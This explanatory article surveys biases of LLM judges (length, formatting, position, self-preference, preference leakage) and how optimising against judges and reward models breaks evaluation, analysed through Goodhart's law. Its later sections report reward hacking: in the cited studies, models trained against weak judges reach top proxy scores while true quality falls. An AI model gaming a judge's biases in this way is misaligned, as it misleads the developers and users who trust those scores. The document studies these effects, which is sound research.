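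Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs, each with an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long that was written to add no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 is balanced and +1 means that the longer answer always wins. If there are no ties, +0.40 means that it wins 70% of the time. Soumik scored formatting in the same way:

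| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards headings, lists and other formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete versions, in 88 to 100% of cases. This suggests that length bias likely arises because longer answers are often more complete, and some judges keep relying on length when it no longer indicates completeness.

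Norman and colleagues found that length bias had almost disappeared in their test. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, far lower than studies from 2023 had found. However, they used only one judging prompt and switched off reasoning in models that normally use it, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved. The correlations are also strangely low, since even a fair judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer.

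*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still found a large bias when four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length, and the share fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. But GPT-4o mini, a judge in both studies, had a correlation of 0.01 on MT-Bench and a clear preference for longer summaries here, so a judge that passes a length test on one task can fail it on another.

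### Headings and lists

Formatting bias is a preference for headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose with the same content. It was larger than length bias for every judge that Soumik tested except Llama. Claude Sonnet 4 had a slight bias against padding but a strong bias toward formatting, so a developer can't assume that a judge without length bias also lacks formatting bias.

These results show no sign that formatting bias is shrinking. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five judges, had the least formatting bias. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the bias somewhat, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

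Soumik didn't test what causes this bias. One plausible cause is that chatbots learn to write formatted answers because people rated such answers highly during training, and then apply the same preference as judges. The bias affects a ranking only if some models use more formatting than others, but adding headings is one of the easiest changes a developer can make.

### Position in the prompt

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders and see whether it picks the same slot each time.

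Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench by how far the share of verdicts each judge gave to the first answer was from 50%. It was less than half a percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 8 points for GPT-5.4, and 19 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the newest models generally had less position bias than small, cheap ones. Soumik found almost none in any of five judges, but used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie.

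Position matters more in some other tasks. When Zarei and colleagues didn't allow ties, swapping the order of two summaries reversed the choice on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from balance on MT-Bench, but in the summary test in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose whichever answer came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first in both orders once. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified the correct mathematical proof 85% of the time when it came first and 70% when it came second. Newer judges are still affected. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 gave the same verdict after a swap in only 54 to 88% of cases, depending on the experiment and the question.

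Some of these reversals are random. Suppose a judge ignores position and chooses answer X with probability p each time it sees the pair. Its two verdicts will differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is at most 50%, when p is one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals on 55% of pairs across four open-weight judges from 2024, and on 79% for Gemma 2. Chance alone can't explain rates that high.

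Position bias likely arises because judges fall back on position when they can't tell which answer is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found it mostly on pairs of answers close in quality. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article could change which position had the advantage. Allowing ties and asking the judge to assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between orders by 44 to 65%.

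Position bias is less useful to a developer than length or formatting bias, because the benchmarks randomise or swap the order of the two answers. It still moves win rates towards 50%. If a judge picks by position on a quarter of the pairs and prefers a model on 70% of the rest, the model's win rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% = 65%.

### Confident tone

The evidence on tone is older and less consistent. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how five judges responded to words that express certainty or doubt. All five changed some verdicts, but some judges preferred confident wording to hedged wording, while others preferred neutral wording to confident wording. More capable judges were less affected, which suggests that the bias may have shrunk since.

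LLM judges may penalise hedging because people tend to hedge when they are unsure, which makes a hedge weak evidence that an answer is wrong. But a judge that does this also penalises a model for accurately expressing uncertainty. A developer could then raise the model's win rate by training it to sound certain.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's own answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was for answers that were in fact better. Self-preference was harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to favour their own answer when they did. Longer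 reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

Awuni and colleagues found a way to separate bias from quality without known answers. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. One could compare how often the Qwen judge chose Qwen with how often it chose the other families, but this would make any strong family look biased. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the family being judged the same and changed the judge:

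same-family lift = win rate from the family's own judge − average win rate from the other three judges

Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The lift didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers people preferred. These effects are large for a leaderboard, since the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.1 points in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison.

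Familiarity is a likely cause of the same-family effect. The judges assigned tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%, although the correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises related 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can recognise their own text and favour it more when they recognise it better.

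Results on self-preference in newer judges are mixed. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the same coding work by both models. Changing the judge moved the scores by about 4% of the full range, and both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work on average. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) compared 20 models using pairs of answers that two separate judges had scored as equally good, and found that more capable models were often no fairer, and sometimes more biased. Self-preference doesn't seem to fall as models improve in the way that position bias partly has.

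Because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, self-preference would tend to lower the win rate of every model from another family. It would distort the ranking more if some of the tested models were from GPT-4 Turbo's family or were trained on that family's outputs.

### Preference leakage

Many developers train their models on answers written by a stronger model. If the judge is that stronger model or a related one, it can favour the trained model for having picked up the stronger model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name.

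Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the student, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training so that the students wouldn't already have learned from another chatbot. They then compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges.

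For each student, they calculated how far its win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the two teachers' verdicts:

excess = (own − mean) / mean, where mean = (own + other) / 2

Here "own" is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and "other" is its win rate when the rival's teacher judges. If these are 60% and 40%, the mean is 50% and the excess is 20%. The preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. The table gives the averages over both benchmarks:

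| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. But all the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage when paired with each other, perhaps because they have similar preferences. The risk of using a teacher as the judge therefore depends on how much the teachers differ.

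Leakage also occurred when the judge was a different model related to the teacher. With the Mistral students, the score was 8.9% when the judges came from the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% when the judges came from an older series. The score rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear safe level. It also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices.

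The judges did little better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers. Li, Sun and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular traces. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the teacher's style and to 9.8% without its formatting. Preference leakage is therefore partly a preference for style and formatting, passed on through training data.

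A developer can benefit from leakage without knowing it. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and its developers promoted it with GPT-4's verdicts. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Chatbot Arena. This is consistent with leakage, but it is weak evidence because the shift is small and could have other causes. Outsiders can rarely check for leakage because most developers don't disclose their training data.

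### Preferences that people share

If people like headings as much as the judge does, then rewarding headings makes the win rate a better guide to what people prefer.

Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97% for four of the LLM judges and 53% for GPT-4o. People may share the preference, but much more weakly than those four judges. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more, so the judge at 73% might not exaggerate the preference, though those near 97% clearly do.

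LLM judges favor longer answers, and earlier research cited by Zarei and colleagues found that people also rate longer summaries more highly. But people seem to respond to length less mechanically than judges do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People may find a long answer less wordy if they need what it contains.

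Self-preference and preference leakage are harder to defend, because a user has no reason to prefer an answer for resembling the judge's writing. Position bias is an error, since swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which is better.

Even when people share a judge's preference, that preference can be a mistake. Someone asking about a drug dose may prefer a confident, neatly formatted answer to a plain one without noticing that the dose it gives is wrong. A judge that chooses the same answer has predicted the person's preference correctly, but it has also raised the win rate of a model whose answer could hurt them.

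## Why can a judge that ranks models well be misled once models are optimised for it?

A judge can prefer long, heavily formatted answers and still rank models correctly, as long as all the models write answers of similar length and format. The ranking becomes less accurate when some developers start to optimise for length and formatting and others don't.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Treat each model's score as the sum of two parts:

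score = quality + style

"Style" here means anything that the judge rewards but that doesn't make the answer better, such as padding or a resemblance to the judge's own writing. Suppose that quality varies across the models on a leaderboard with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly how far a typical model lies from the average. Style has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to quality. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up, so the score has a variance of 100 + 9 = 109, and

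correlation between score and quality = 10 / √109 = 0.96

Anyone who checked this judge's scores against the models' true quality would conclude that the judge was excellent. Suppose developers then learn that style raises scores, and some pursue it much harder than others, until the standard deviation of style is also 10. The correlation between score and quality falls to 10 / √200 = 0.71, although the judge is the same and the models vary in quality as much as before.

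| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of style | 3 | 10 |
| Correlation between score and quality | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Pairs of models in the right order | 91% | 75% |
| Average difference in quality behind a 10-point lead | 9.2 | 5.0 |

The last two rows assume that quality and style follow normal distributions (bell curves).

A judge's bias does damage when it raises some developers' scores more than others'. A bias that raises every score equally can't change the winner, a point that *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes for any panel of judges.

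The score's accuracy also depends on which developers pursue style. If the best teams also work hardest on style, so that quality and style correlate at 0.5, the score still correlates with quality at 0.87. If weaker teams use style to catch up and the correlation is −0.5, the score's correlation with quality drops to 0.50. A judge's accuracy on last year's models therefore doesn't guarantee its accuracy on this year's. Dubois and colleagues similarly warned that length may predict people's preferences well at first, but less well once developers optimise for it.

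### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can affect the same leaderboard at once.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the model with the highest score tends to have a large error in its favour as well as high quality. NVIDIA ran this risk when it used MT-Bench to choose a checkpoint and then reported that checkpoint's MT-Bench score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. The winner's score overstates its quality, but this doesn't mean that selection has failed.

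### Picking the best of 16 answers

A developer can raise a score without training the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or a reward model scores them, and the developer submits the highest-scoring one. One AlpacaEval entry was named Samba-CoE-v0.2-best-of-16.

Suppose that the 16 answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 and in style with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so

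rise in score = 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97

Quality makes up 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the score, and it accounts for the same share of the rise:

rise in quality = 0.80 × 1.97 = 1.58

The other 0.39 is style. The user still gets a good result, since picking by quality directly would have gained only 1.77, but the score overstates the improvement by a quarter.

A worse judge makes the improvement look bigger. If style had a standard deviation of 1, the score would rise by 2.50 and quality by only 1.25.

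*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule for the overstatement, and Arbuzov derives an equivalent one:

overstatement = (1 − λ) × σ × mₙ

Here λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, σ is the score's standard deviation, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of a parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

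According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making by machines, regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In the example, this means multiplying the rise in score by 0.8. On a leaderboard, λ is hard to know because it changes with developers' behaviour. In the example of many models, λ fell from 0.92 to 0.50 even though the judge did not change.

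### Picking the best of 16 models

The error in a score can also be pure luck. Suppose that a developer has 16 versions of a model, all exactly as good as the reference model. The developer tests each on 805 prompts, and every prompt produces an independent yes-or-no verdict with a 50% chance of a win. The standard error of each win rate is

100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) = 1.76 points

The highest-scoring of the 16 versions will score on average 1.766 × 1.76 = 3.1 points above 50%. The developer can therefore publish a win rate of about 53% for a model that is no better than the reference or the other 15 versions. If the developer tested that model again on new prompts, its expected win rate would be 50%.

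Luck matters somewhat less on the real AlpacaEval, because the judge's probabilities vary less than yes-or-no verdicts. Versions of one model also tend to win and lose on the same prompts, so they share much of their luck. If half of the variance is shared by all 16 versions, the expected gain falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much selecting the top-scoring model inflates its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, using results for 208 models. They repeatedly drew random samples of the prompts, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling this gap because the samples were smaller than the full set, they lowered the leader's win rate from 77.83% to 77.29%. They also placed three models in the leading group, because the results on the prompts weren't enough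 to determine their order.

Half a point is much less than three, but the correction covers only luck among the models on the leaderboard. It doesn't cover the extra luck a developer gains by privately testing many versions and submitting the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated this selection for Chatbot Arena and found that the expected best score rose with the number of private variants.

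Halving the inflation takes about four times as many prompts. The largest correction Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues found was 3.86 points, on a test with only 50 tasks.

Random error can make a harmful change look like progress. Suppose a change to a model lowers its true win rate by 2 points, and the random error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The test will wrongly show a gain about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured result will exceed the true one by about 3 points on average. A developer who tries many changes and keeps all those that seem to help will keep some that lower the true win rate.

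### Beyond the range where the judge was reliable

If the error in the judge's scores is normally distributed, harder selection still improves quality on average, but by less than the scores suggest. Extremal Goodhart is more serious, because optimisation can push answers into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised. The proxy may rest on a simplification that works only for ordinary cases, or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change past some point. They illustrate the second with wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

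Answer length is an example of the first. Expanding an answer from 50 words to 200 often adds something the user needs, but expanding it from 800 to 2,000 may add mostly padding. A judge that treats longer as better will therefore make few mistakes on ordinary answers and many on very long ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as its example, reporting that models optimised against a reward model sometimes produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

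A change to the best-of-16 example shows how quality can fall. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something the judge overrates, adding 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. With 16 answers, such an answer appears only 1.6% of the time, and the average gain in quality is still about 1.55. With 5,000 answers, at least one appears more than 99% of the time, and the judge picks it. The developer then gets the best of about five overrated answers instead of the best of 5,000. The score rises by about 11 points, but the gain in quality falls to about 1.

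How much harm optimising for a judge can do depends on the judge's rare, very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest scores can correlate negatively with the goal.

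*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for training. When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are relatively common), a model trained on it can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than before, even if training penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure remains a theoretical risk for them, but the paper doesn't rule it out for future reward models.

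### Changing the feature directly

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without changing what made it track quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better. Picking a longer answer would then often mean picking a more informative one, but telling a model to write more wouldn't give it more information to include.

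Dubois and colleagues moved GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate, before any correction for length, across a range of 41 points by adding a sentence to the prompt. The model scores 50.0% when compared with its own standard answers. It scored 64.3% when told to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information.

The instruction can also change which model wins. With standard prompts, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had nearly equal win rates, at 15.7% and 15.8%. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 rose to 24.4%, well above GPT-4's standard result. Some of the added detail may have been useful, so these changes may not be entirely distortion, but neither model had become more knowledgeable.

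### When developers have goals of their own

In adversarial Goodhart, one party chooses the measure and another, with different goals, responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases like the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. A leaderboard similarly offers publicity for high scores, while its readers want good answers.

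A team that mistakenly relies on a bad proxy harms itself, because it gets a worse model than it wanted. Here the harm can fall on readers instead, since a team that wants publicity can get it by misleading them.

Some responses are deliberate attacks on the scoring method. Dubois and colleagues anticipated one when they designed the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the reference model's. A developer could truncate the model's bad answers, and the correction would then attribute their losses to their short length and restore the score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues limited how much of a model's losses the formula can attribute to length.

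### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation from the first gains to the decline. They needed far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, which they called the "gold" score, as true quality. They then used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

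They tested two methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far each had moved the model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the optimised model gives every possible answer the same probability as the original did, and it grows as the two drift apart. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

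KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. With d = √KL as the distance, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the original model. The constant α mainly sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted both constants to the data separately for each method. They note that the second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

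For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The following table shows the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
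| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 answers. A developer who generates 60,000 gets a worse result than one who stops at 16, but can see only the proxy's score, which keeps rising.

Quality rises at first because high-scoring answers differ from typical ones mostly in ways that any reasonable judge would reward, such as following the instructions or avoiding an obvious error. Once the model has made most of these improvements, more of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit the proxy's mistakes. The model's answers also become less like those the proxy was trained on, so the proxy makes more mistakes.

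Gao and colleagues connect the constants α and β to variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart, reflected in α, makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy's score. It can't make quality fall if the noise is normally distributed, so they attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, reflected in β.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and so allowed more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the optimised model mattered less, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance. If this carries over to leaderboards, developers can optimise further against a better judge before quality suffers.

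Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the gold score came from a model, so the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes that people make when they compare answers. The language models, from the GPT-3 family, were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for more capable models.

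Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In theory and experiment, the achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

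where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more true improvement and may do harm. Extra data raises this limit very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits how win rates judged by GPT-4 changed as models trained on preference data. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, so they showed the over-optimisation but didn't cause it.

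*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) used an LLM judge's score as the goal when optimising a system that proposes hypotheses about machine-learning experiments. The judge rated novelty and quality. Before optimisation, it tended to give higher quality ratings to sets with more true hypotheses, but higher novelty ratings to less plausible ones.

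After optimisation, 35 to 43% of the hypotheses were true, compared with 80 to 96% when the same language models proposed hypotheses directly. A second judge rated the optimised sets higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons. The researchers ran the optimiser only once, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Still, the result shows that optimising for a score that partly tracks the truth can produce a smaller share of true hypotheses.

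### A good average and bad choices

A judge can also fail at selection without extreme optimisation. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four reasonable answers from versions of Llama. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which a developer might accept as good enough for choosing answers.

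Landesberg then let GPT-5 pick the best answer to each prompt and calculated how much of the possible gain it captured:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. The result was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. The overall correlation was higher because it also reflects how well GPT-5 identifies prompts on which every answer scores low. GPT-5 largely matched the reference scores on which prompts those were, and differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores. But knowing that a prompt is hard doesn't help a judge choose among the answers to it.

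Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt an identical score 67% of the time. If a judge gives the same score to four answers whose true scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the developer has to pick one at random and gets 0.74 on average.

Landesberg found the same gap with five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
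|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the other judges, so LLM judges don't inherently fail this way. But even its correlation across all answers overstated how well it could choose between them.

When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation as a judge rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart. A leaderboard can also make its judge look better than it is if it includes many weak models that any judge would put at the bottom.

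When choosing between two answers, GPT-5 captured 61% of the possible gain by comparing them directly, up from 21% by scoring them separately. The improvement came partly because GPT-5 rarely called a tie when comparing directly. The advantage disappeared in a small test of 40 prompts with four answers each, where GPT-5 captured 69% of the gain by comparing every possible pair and 80% by scoring the answers separately.

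Best-of-n selection can still be a good method. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that it leads to over-optimisation when n is large, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is optimal for achieving a high win rate if the developer tunes it properly and the reward model meets some minimal conditions.

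Landesberg's results also don't mean that judges rank whole models badly, which he treats as a separate task. A leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts for each model, which mostly cancels out random mistakes but not bias. Adding judges may not remove the bias either. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Random error falls to 29% of a single judge's, so the panel's scores look much more precise but are almost as biased.

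## What happens to a model trained to please a judge?

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues tested models before and after preference optimisation, using Arena-Hard and 19 benchmarks with known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had rated. The training therefore favoured answers that GPT-4 rated higher, and a closely related model, GPT-4 Turbo, then scored the trained models on Arena-Hard.

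Each row of the table names the dataset on which the model had first learned to follow instructions:

| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled. The training also raised its safety score by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 on each score. But its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, which is also more than the margin of error. Its 1.9-point rise in instruction following could be chance, because those scores have margins of about 3.5 points. All three models lost some world knowledge while their Arena-Hard scores rose, so the Arena-Hard gains did not mean that the models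 had improved at every important ability.

The table doesn't show that the judge was wrong about the answers it compared. Feuer and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the old and new answers, and people might have preferred the new ones too. The table also doesn't show that training a model to please a judge always reduces its knowledge. When the researchers used ORPO instead of DPO, the UltraChat model's world knowledge score rose slightly, from 23.2 to 23.6, although its safety score fell from 47.9 to 43.1. They also cite earlier work that found such losses only in small models.

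### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better judge would solve the problem. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a strong model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

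Some of the small judges learned to give a score straight away. Others learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practising with a reward for accurate scores:

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

Here s is gpt-oss-120b's score, ŝ is the small judge's score, and 81 is the square of the largest possible error. If gpt-oss-120b scores an answer 8 and the judge scores it 5, the judge earns 1 − 9/81 = 0.89.

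The researchers then trained three small chat models against these judges with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it.

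With judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, its scores kept rising. The table compares the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before this training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with the result of training against them:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did models trained against it end with high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
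| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, practice only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, practice only | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation and practice | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation and practice | 89.3 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 14B judge with criteria for each prompt had the highest agreement, but the models trained against it failed. Although the 4B judge that had imitated the reasoning agreed less often, gpt-oss-120b rated the models trained against it highly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly found that asking a judge for finer-grained ratings often improved the models trained on them but didn't consistently make the judge more accurate.

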